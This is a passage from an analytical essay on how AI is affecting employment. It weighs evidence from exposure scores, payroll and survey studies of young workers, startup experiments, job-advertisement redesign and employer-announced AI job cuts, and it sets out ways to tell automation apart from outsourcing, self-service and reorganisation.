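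The effect of exposure also changed over time. New technology that matched manual tasks consistently reduced employment, while technology that matched mental tasks was associated with employment growth until the 1960s and decline afterwards. An exposure score calibrated on office work before computers would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the next half-century. Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse a long trend by favouring occupations with lower pay and less education, but this depends on their assumption that AI will mostly take over mental tasks that need little experience.

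### White-collar occupations since 2012

If exposure scores measure the effect of AI, they should not predict employment in the years before anyone could use it. Gan tested this by following 323 white-collar occupations through the federal survey of employers from 2012 to 2025. The table compares occupations ten points apart, out of 100, on either the share of work that consists of producing something rather than judging it or the exposure score from 2023. Each estimate holds constant the other measure and how routine the work is.

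| Period | Yearly growth if producing work is ten points higher | Yearly growth if exposure is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–16 | −1.05% | −0.45% |
| 2016–19 | −1.25% | −0.72% |
| 2019–22 | −1.00% | −0.54% |
| 2022–25 | −1.16% | −0.89% |

The 2023 scores therefore correlate with slower growth even between 2012 and 2016, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. For producing work, Gan found no break after 2022 in the link with exposure. The link was stronger than during the pandemic, but not significantly stronger than between 2016 and 2019. Gan's test could detect only large changes in this link, so it could have missed a modest effect of AI.

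Most of the pattern came from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and management. When Gan compared occupations within the same family, the estimate for producing work fell by four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The families differ in education, regulation, remote work and how easily firms can send the work abroad, and any of these could explain why they grew at different rates.

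Gan then compared the same occupation across industries that differed in their use of AI in 2017. Occupations with a lot of producing work shrank faster after 2022 in industries where more firms had used AI. But the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though less certain, and the link with AI disappeared once Gan allowed for the industries' use of specialised software.

In a newsletter analysis of the same federal survey, the economist Gad Levanon found no sign that exposed occupations were shrinking. He compared two exposure scores with employment growth from 2023 to 2025 in 29 white-collar groups, after allowing for growth in their industries. The correlation was +0.28 for a score by Felten and colleagues and +0.05 for the 2023 score. If high exposure led to job losses, both should have been clearly negative. With only 29 groups, though, a correlation must be above about +0.37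 or below about −0.37 to be distinguishable from zero. The test therefore makes a strong link between exposure and decline unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

Office and administrative jobs shrank by about 5 per cent a year in this period, while the numbers of engineers, lawyers and operations managers grew. Liu and colleagues expect the opposite shift, though their forecast covers a longer period. Levanon thinks the jobs most at risk are those whose output an employer can fully specify and check, because little remains of them once AI does the exposed tasks. Levanon proposed this explanation after the results were known, but also predicted that three occupations which are still growing or stable, including claims adjusters and cost estimators, will start to shrink within two or three years, which will allow a proper test.

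Other studies of whole occupations have also found little overall effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises several of them, including one that found employment rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaced work more directly.

### The dispute over young workers

The scores have predicted employment better for people at the start of their careers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by three Stanford economists, uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores.

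Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent.

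Even for young workers, the scores do not reliably predict whether employment in a particular occupation will grow. Young workers' employment grew in about 60 per cent of the least exposed occupations, but also in about 30 per cent of the most exposed.

Critics have proposed other causes, and the Stanford team allowed for several of them. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

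| The estimate allows for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The table supports this, but their measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on offices.

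Estimates of how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment depend on the data used. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link shrank sharply once they allowed for remote work. The Stanford team copied their method as closely as possible with the payroll records, and the link remained.

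Controlling for education reduces the gap most, but the reason is unclear. Graduates may have had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what students learn from books, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

The payroll sample is not typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's large household survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ widely for education, health and public administration. The Stanford team warns against applying its figures to the whole economy and does not claim that AI caused the gap.

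Two studies have since looked for the pattern in public data. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records of jobs by industry and state up to the end of 2025. They found that young workers' employment had fallen about 16 per cent more, relative to older workers', in exposed industries than in others. The equivalent figure was 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after that of 2008–09, so young workers in these industries can lose ground on this scale without generative AI. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, and this time they apparently did not.

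Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored the same tasks at four stages of AI, from the years before chatbots to AI agents that carry out several steps on their own. They then compared changes in exposure with the monthly US household survey up to June 2026. Occupations whose exposure rose most did not lose employment overall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation rise in exposure. They found no such fall when they made the same comparison for 2017 to 2022.

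Most of this decline came from office support and customer service, while technical occupations contributed little. The decline was especially large among young people without degrees, which makes it harder to attribute all of it to the problems of recent graduates. Controlling for each occupation's existing level of remote work reduced the estimate by up to half. Young workers' unemployment did not rise, which fits the Stanford finding that firms hired fewer of them instead of dismissing more.

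Evidence from other countries is mixed. Dominski and colleagues cite a British study that found declines for young workers, and Meng and Chen cite a French one that found less hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs. But Dominski and colleagues also cite three studies of Nordic records that found little effect on young workers, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1 per cent in Denmark. Nordic and American occupations involve much the same tasks, so their exposure scores would be much the same. The different outcomes must come from how much employers use AI, how they respond to it, or something unrelated to AI.

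### One decline, several explanations

Suppose a score correctly predicts that an occupation will shrink. That still doesn't show that AI did the work. Levanon reports that the number of customer service representatives in the United States grew by 3.2 per cent a year, relative to their industries, from 2015 to 2019 and shrank by 4.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Almost 3 million people do this job, and its tasks are mostly conversation and record-keeping, which language models do well. An employer could cut these posts in several ways:

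| What the employer changes | Who or what deals with the question afterwards | What happens to the total number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers customers | A machine | Little change |
| Customers look up their own accounts online | The customer | Little change, but staff receive fewer |
| A call centre abroad takes the calls | Another firm | Little change |
| The firm rewrites a confusing bill | Nobody | Falls |

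The official count of representatives would fall in every case. Bessen adds that firms may move work from clerks at headquarters to managers in the regions. Levanon acknowledges that offshoring or a change of job title could also explain the declines.

The explanations are hard to separate because the features that make a task easy for AI often also make it easy to relocate or eliminate. An employer that can write down exactly what it wants and check the result can give the instructions to a model or a contractor. Levanon describes coding to someone else's specification as the part of software work that is easiest to automate and to send abroad.

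*Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, however, found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. This weakens the case for offshoring as a hidden cause, but not the case for domestic outsourcing, self-service or redesign.

The strongest evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that automation reduced employment comes from records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the share of use that hands tasks over to the AI. It did not fall significantly where people mostly used Claude to help with tasks. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference. Outsourcing might, because the tasks that people can hand over to Claude are probably also the easiest to hand over to another firm.

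The Stanford team also found declines in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, and took this as evidence that outsourcing was not the only cause. But tellers lost work mainly because customers began to bank online, so self-service remains a possible explanation. A fall in hiring doesn't establish that AI was the cause either, since an employer can also stop replacing people after outsourcing or redesigning their work. Cabot Bank cut its exceptions department this way, without any layoffs.

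### Designs that could separate the explanations

Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not would remove trends that affect an occupation everywhere. The Stanford team could not do this because ADP anonymises the firms in its records. The closest substitute was to compare states, and employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states where people used Claude most. Those states may also differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

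Comparisons between firms also have a weakness, because a firm may adopt AI and reorganise in the same month, and the comparison would then measure the combined effect. Different adoption dates help show when the effect occurred, as they did when American cities changed to dial telephones, but they don't separate the effect of the technology from that of the changes made alongside it.

Records that follow workers from one employer to another would help to identify outsourcing, as the German social security files did. For customer service, researchers would also need data on firms' payments to call centres abroad. Meng and Chen conclude that progress depends on employers' records of recruitment, replacement, contracts and departures, linked to a measure of AI use taken before the decision.

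Records of the work itself would be more direct evidence. If a firm logged every customer question and who or what resolved it, a researcher could fill in the table above with real numbers. A fall in the total number of questions would suggest redesign, and a rise in the share that customers resolved on the website would suggest self-service.

A firm could also separate AI from reorganisation with an experiment. It would divide its teams at random into four groups and change the tool, the division of work, both or neither. In this invented example, the figures are hours of staff time for 100 cases:

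| | Same division of work | New division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 40 |
| With AI | 42 | 25 |

AI alone saves 8 hours, reorganisation alone saves 10, and the two together save 25, so 7 hours come only from combining them. A researcher who compared each step with the one before would credit AI with 8 hours and reorganisation with 17 if the firm introduced AI first, but AI with 15 and reorganisation with 10 if it reorganised first. Researchers can measure the 7 hours separately in an experiment with four groups (neither change, AI only, reorganisation only and both), but not from the records of a firm that made the changes in one order.

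Such an experiment would measure hours, not jobs. To forecast employment from the hours saved, the researcher would also need to know whether customers would bring the firm more cases once each one cost less to handle.

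## How firms are reorganising around AI

An experiment on 515 young companies in autumn 2025 came close to separating the effect of AI from that of reorganisation. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) gave all the companies the same AI tools and training, then showed about half of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

### The experiment on 515 startups

The companies took part in an online programme for founders. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median company had four people, and that each company received about $25,000 worth of AI services and a three-hour technical class every week. The team sorted the companies by continent, commercial progress and existing use of AI, then randomly assigned them to two groups that attended different one-hour weekly workshops. The control group studied general business methods, such as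 how to test an idea on customers. The treated group studied diagrams of other companies' work before and after AI.

One workshop example was FazeShift, which sells a system for collecting unpaid invoices. In the usual process, a clerk moves data between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email, over eight steps that alternate between people and software. If an AI tool had only drafted the clerk's emails, the clerk would still have had to move the data. FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left people the cases the AI flagged, which makes the sequence an AI chain of the kind Demirer and colleagues modelled.

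Another example is Gamma, which makes presentation software. Normally a product manager writes a specification for a designer, who passes the design to an engineer, who passes the result to a tester. At Gamma, AI generates versions of a new feature and one product manager releases them. This removed three hand-offs but created a new task, designing tests of the AI's output.

| Outcome | Treated companies compared with the control group |
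|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups had the same tools, so access to AI cannot explain why their results were so different. But the workshops showed founders new ways to organise and also encouraged them to use AI in more parts of the company and in their products. The treated companies therefore used more AI, and no group reorganised without it, so the trial cannot show how much of the extra revenue came from dividing the work differently.

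The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so the typical company probably gained much less than the average. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper, adds that the team counted completed tasks but did not measure errors or the quality of the work. That omission matters if one bad step can spoil the rest, as in the O-ring model.

The trial's hiring result does not support Nielsen's conclusion that AI caused no job losses. In the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the team planned to measure demand for labour by the kinds of skill each company expected to advertise for, not by its number of employees. A company with four people also has few posts to cut, and the programme lasted only about ten weeks.

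The treated companies earned nearly twice as much while seeking the same range of staff. If that lasts, the jobs at risk are those the companies would otherwise have created as they grew, and those at competitors that lose customers to them. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that replaced a chain of dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collector with a sequence of AI modules. It is unclear whether the startup ever employed people in these roles. If it did not, nobody lost a job there, but a company growing in the usual way would have hired them.

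### Companies built around AI

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others founded in the same industry at about the same time. They used workforce records to count staff at nearly 2,900 companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new firms, and at tens of thousands of other companies with venture capital.

The AI-native companies in the Y Combinator group were 25 per cent smaller than the other startups. Managers and entry-level workers each had a share of staff about 15 per cent lower, while the share of engineers was 13 per cent higher. The hierarchy was flatter by half a level of seniority. Investors nonetheless valued the AI-native companies about as highly as the others.

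The average AI startup in this group had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup had 42, according to HRD America's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* This 69 per cent gap shrinks to 25 per cent once Kim and Koning adjust for industry and starting date. In the larger sample the gap is 12 per cent. Since those two characteristics explain so much of the raw gap, others that Kim and Koning could not measure may explain some of the rest.

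The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* highlights the credentials of the people these companies hire. Founders who can recruit experienced engineers from good universities might run small teams with few managers whatever they were selling. The startups' valuations are also weak evidence that small teams produce as much as large ones, because investors may pay more for any company associated with AI.

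Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could make a company smaller. Its staff could use AI tools to work faster, or the company could build AI into its product. Job advertisements at AI-native companies mentioned tools such as the coding assistant Cursor about 2.6 times as often as those at other startups, but mentioning these tools did not predict a smaller staff after controlling for other factors. Companies with AI in the product had about ten fewer employees than similar companies without it.

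The staffing gap between AI-native companies and their peers was widest in service industries such as healthcare and media, where AI-native companies had about 30 per cent as many staff. A company that sells tutoring by software, for example, needs engineers instead of tutors. Any resulting job losses among tutors occur at other firms, as when new meat-packing companies displaced older ones.

An exposure score for the startup's own staff would not help predict these job losses, since the affected workers were never on its payroll. A score for tutors might show that they are exposed, but the number of jobs lost would depend on how many customers switched and how many new customers the lower price attracted.

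The smaller share of managers might also result from having fewer juniors. In Garicano's model, managers answer the questions that workers cannot, and new recruits presumably ask the most, so a company with few juniors would need fewer managers even if AI did none of the managers' work. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations and warn that smaller companies do not necessarily mean fewer jobs across the economy.

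### Startups that already existed

Tracking companies founded before ChatGPT avoids part of the problem, because their founders could not have designed them around it. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They calculated each startup's exposure from its staff's occupations just before ChatGPT's release, then used online career profiles to see who joined and left.

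Employment fell by 8 per cent at a fully exposed startup within two quarters of the release, though no real startup is likely to be fully exposed. The average startup had 11 employees and an exposure of 31 per cent, so it lost about a quarter of one job if the effect is proportional.

The losses fell mainly on junior staff and those who carried out other people's plans. Larger firms mostly reduced hiring, but the startups shrank because people left. Roughly half of those who left took about six months longer to find work, and many moved to lower-paid jobs that were less exposed to AI.

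At the more exposed startups, contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 64 per cent, and the chance of reaching the top quarter for sales rose by 20 per cent. Gupta and colleagues infer that the remaining employees took over the work of those who had left, though career profiles cannot confirm this. If they are right, the startups reorganised work as well as automating it, since people still do part of it with AI's help.

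The decline happened so quickly that AI may not be the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that large companies could not have based staffing decisions on AI so early. The business version of ChatGPT, with its assurances about data security, appeared only in August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10 per cent of large businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

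This objection is less convincing for startups, which can adopt a tool without a long approval process. Gupta and colleagues found the largest reductions where the founder could write code, as one would expect if AI was the cause. They also found no sign that shifts in venture funding, remote work or offshoring explained the result.

New companies made up for the lost jobs. In the more exposed combinations of industry and state, the number of startups formed rose by 6 per cent while their average size fell by 4 per cent, and total startup employment hardly changed. The share of senior and managerial jobs rose by half a percentage point. This can be consistent with the low share of managers at AI-native companies, because Gupta and colleagues count managers together with other senior staff, and a company can have many experienced engineers but few managers.

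### How employers rewrite jobs

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* covers the wider economy, not only startups. It uses a sample of 9.4 million job advertisements, drawn from more than 188 million in the US between January 2021 and June 2025. One AI model listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another labelled them with a rubric based on the one from 2023. Unlike a score based on O*NET, the resulting exposure score can change as soon as an employer rewrites a job.

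The average exposure of advertised jobs peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. Employers could have caused the fall by advertising fewer exposed jobs, which the team calls *hiring reallocation*, or by removing exposed tasks from the jobs they advertised, which it calls *job redesign*. To separate the two, the team grouped advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. An invented example with two kinds of job shows the method:

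| | Share of advertisements before | Exposure before | Share of advertisements after | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Driver | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.32 |

The average would have fallen by 0.04 if only the shares had changed, and by 0.05 if only the analysts' tasks had changed. It fell by 0.08, which is 0.01 less than the sum. The difference is the interaction between the two changes, since the redesign affected fewer advertisements once employers were looking for fewer analysts.

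From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation accounts for 52 per cent of the fall since 2021, redesign for 39.5 per cent and the interaction between the two for the rest. For senior jobs, reallocation accounts for about 71 per cent of the fall. For junior jobs, employers changed both the kinds of job they advertised and the tasks in them.

Rising interest rates are a strong alternative explanation for the reallocation. Iscenko and Millet point out that exposed occupations are concentrated in interest-sensitive sectors, such as finance and information, and that job advertisements for them began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Interest rates explain the redesign of jobs less well, since a firm that hires fewer analysts has no obvious reason to describe the analyst's tasks differently.

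However, the study's groups do not identify individual employers. If banks with old-fashioned analyst jobs kept hiring while more digital banks stopped, the average analyst advertisement would change even if no bank had redesigned its jobs. Employers may also have changed how they write advertisements, perhaps by using AI to draft them. The redesign figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much of the decline came from employers changing the work itself.

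Job advertisements also do not show what happened to a task that is no longer listed. An employer might drop report-writing from an analyst's advertisement because AI writes the reports, because a manager does, or because nobody reads them. Reorganisation also does not always eliminate jobs. The paper cites a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces using chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, with no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

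### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms used AI widely but not deeply, often by buying subscriptions. On balance, the firms expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected deeper cuts to routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add more technical staff.

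In November 2026, US employers cited AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts, 28 per cent of all those announced that month, according to HRD America's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total for the year to November was 142,393, about 21 per cent of announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It records the reasons employers give but does not check them.

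The monthly figures rise and fall with a few large announcements. Employers cited AI in 112,713 job cuts up to July (Green, 2026, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*), which leaves only about 8,700 for August, September and October together. November alone had more than twice that number. Neither AI's abilities nor most firms' use of it can have changed so abruptly.

Consumer-goods companies announced the most cuts in November. One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to reduce the workforce that makes and distributes its products by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Much of that reduction has yet to happen, and some of it may never happen. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, also shows that employers announced 41 per cent fewer cuts from January to November than in the same months of 2025. That fall is weak evidence about AI either way, since more than half of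 it came from government, which had cut heavily the year before.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Green that mass replacement of workers by AI was not visible in the labour data. National data can hide losses in a few occupations or among young workers, so some companies that blame AI for job cuts may be right. But companies have reasons to mention AI whether or not it caused the cuts. Investors may prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about weak sales, much as "reengineering" sounded better than "layoffs" in the 1990s.

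Green suggests that a plan looks like ordinary cost cutting if it does not name the work being redesigned. The announcements that HRD America lists vary by this standard. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, at least identified the kind of work. It cut 4,000 support staff, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it needed "less heads with AI". The payments company Block cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited "intelligence tools" in general. The list also includes about 600 jobs at Meta's AI division, where the connection with AI could be only that the employees were building it.

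Air Canada laid off middle managers as part of an effort to streamline the company with digital and AI tools. This resembles the removal of management layers in the 1980s and 1990s, except that firms can now attribute the cuts to a new technology.

### Testing two of the announcements

The table uses Salesforce and Air Canada to illustrate the test for telling automation from reorganisation. Its entries are possibilities, not reports of what the companies did.

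| Who or what does the task afterwards? | Salesforce's support staff | Air Canada's middle managers |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | AI answers customers' questions | Software prepares schedules and reports |
| Another employee | Engineers or sales staff take the hard questions | Other managers supervise more people, or staff decide more for themselves |
| The customer | Customers find answers on help pages | Passengers change their own bookings, so there are fewer staff to manage |
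| Another firm | A contractor takes the calls | A supplier runs the operation, with its own managers |
| Nobody | Salesforce fixes the faults that prompted the questions | The airline drops some meetings and approvals |

Benioff's remark supports the first row for Salesforce, and language models answer routine questions well, so it is reasonable to conclude that automation played a part. But the remark isn't enough to tell what share of the 4,000 jobs automation accounts for. To work that out, an outsider would need the same records of customers' questions and payments to contractors that could explain the national decline in customer service jobs.

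The public record on Air Canada is too limited to show which row applies. AI could have reduced the need for managers by answering their staff's questions, as Garicano's model allows, or the airline could have given each manager more people to supervise without using AI. Records of who reported to whom before and after the layoffs would show whether the remaining managers took on more people, but not what made this possible.

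Later hiring would also help show what happened to the work. If either company advertised similar jobs within a year or two, the work probably still needed doing, and the machine or colleague that took it over had been unable to handle it. UPS had to hire more drivers after its redesign for a similar reason. If a contractor advertised the jobs instead, the work had moved to another firm, and the original announcement would have attributed to AI job cuts that came from outsourcing.
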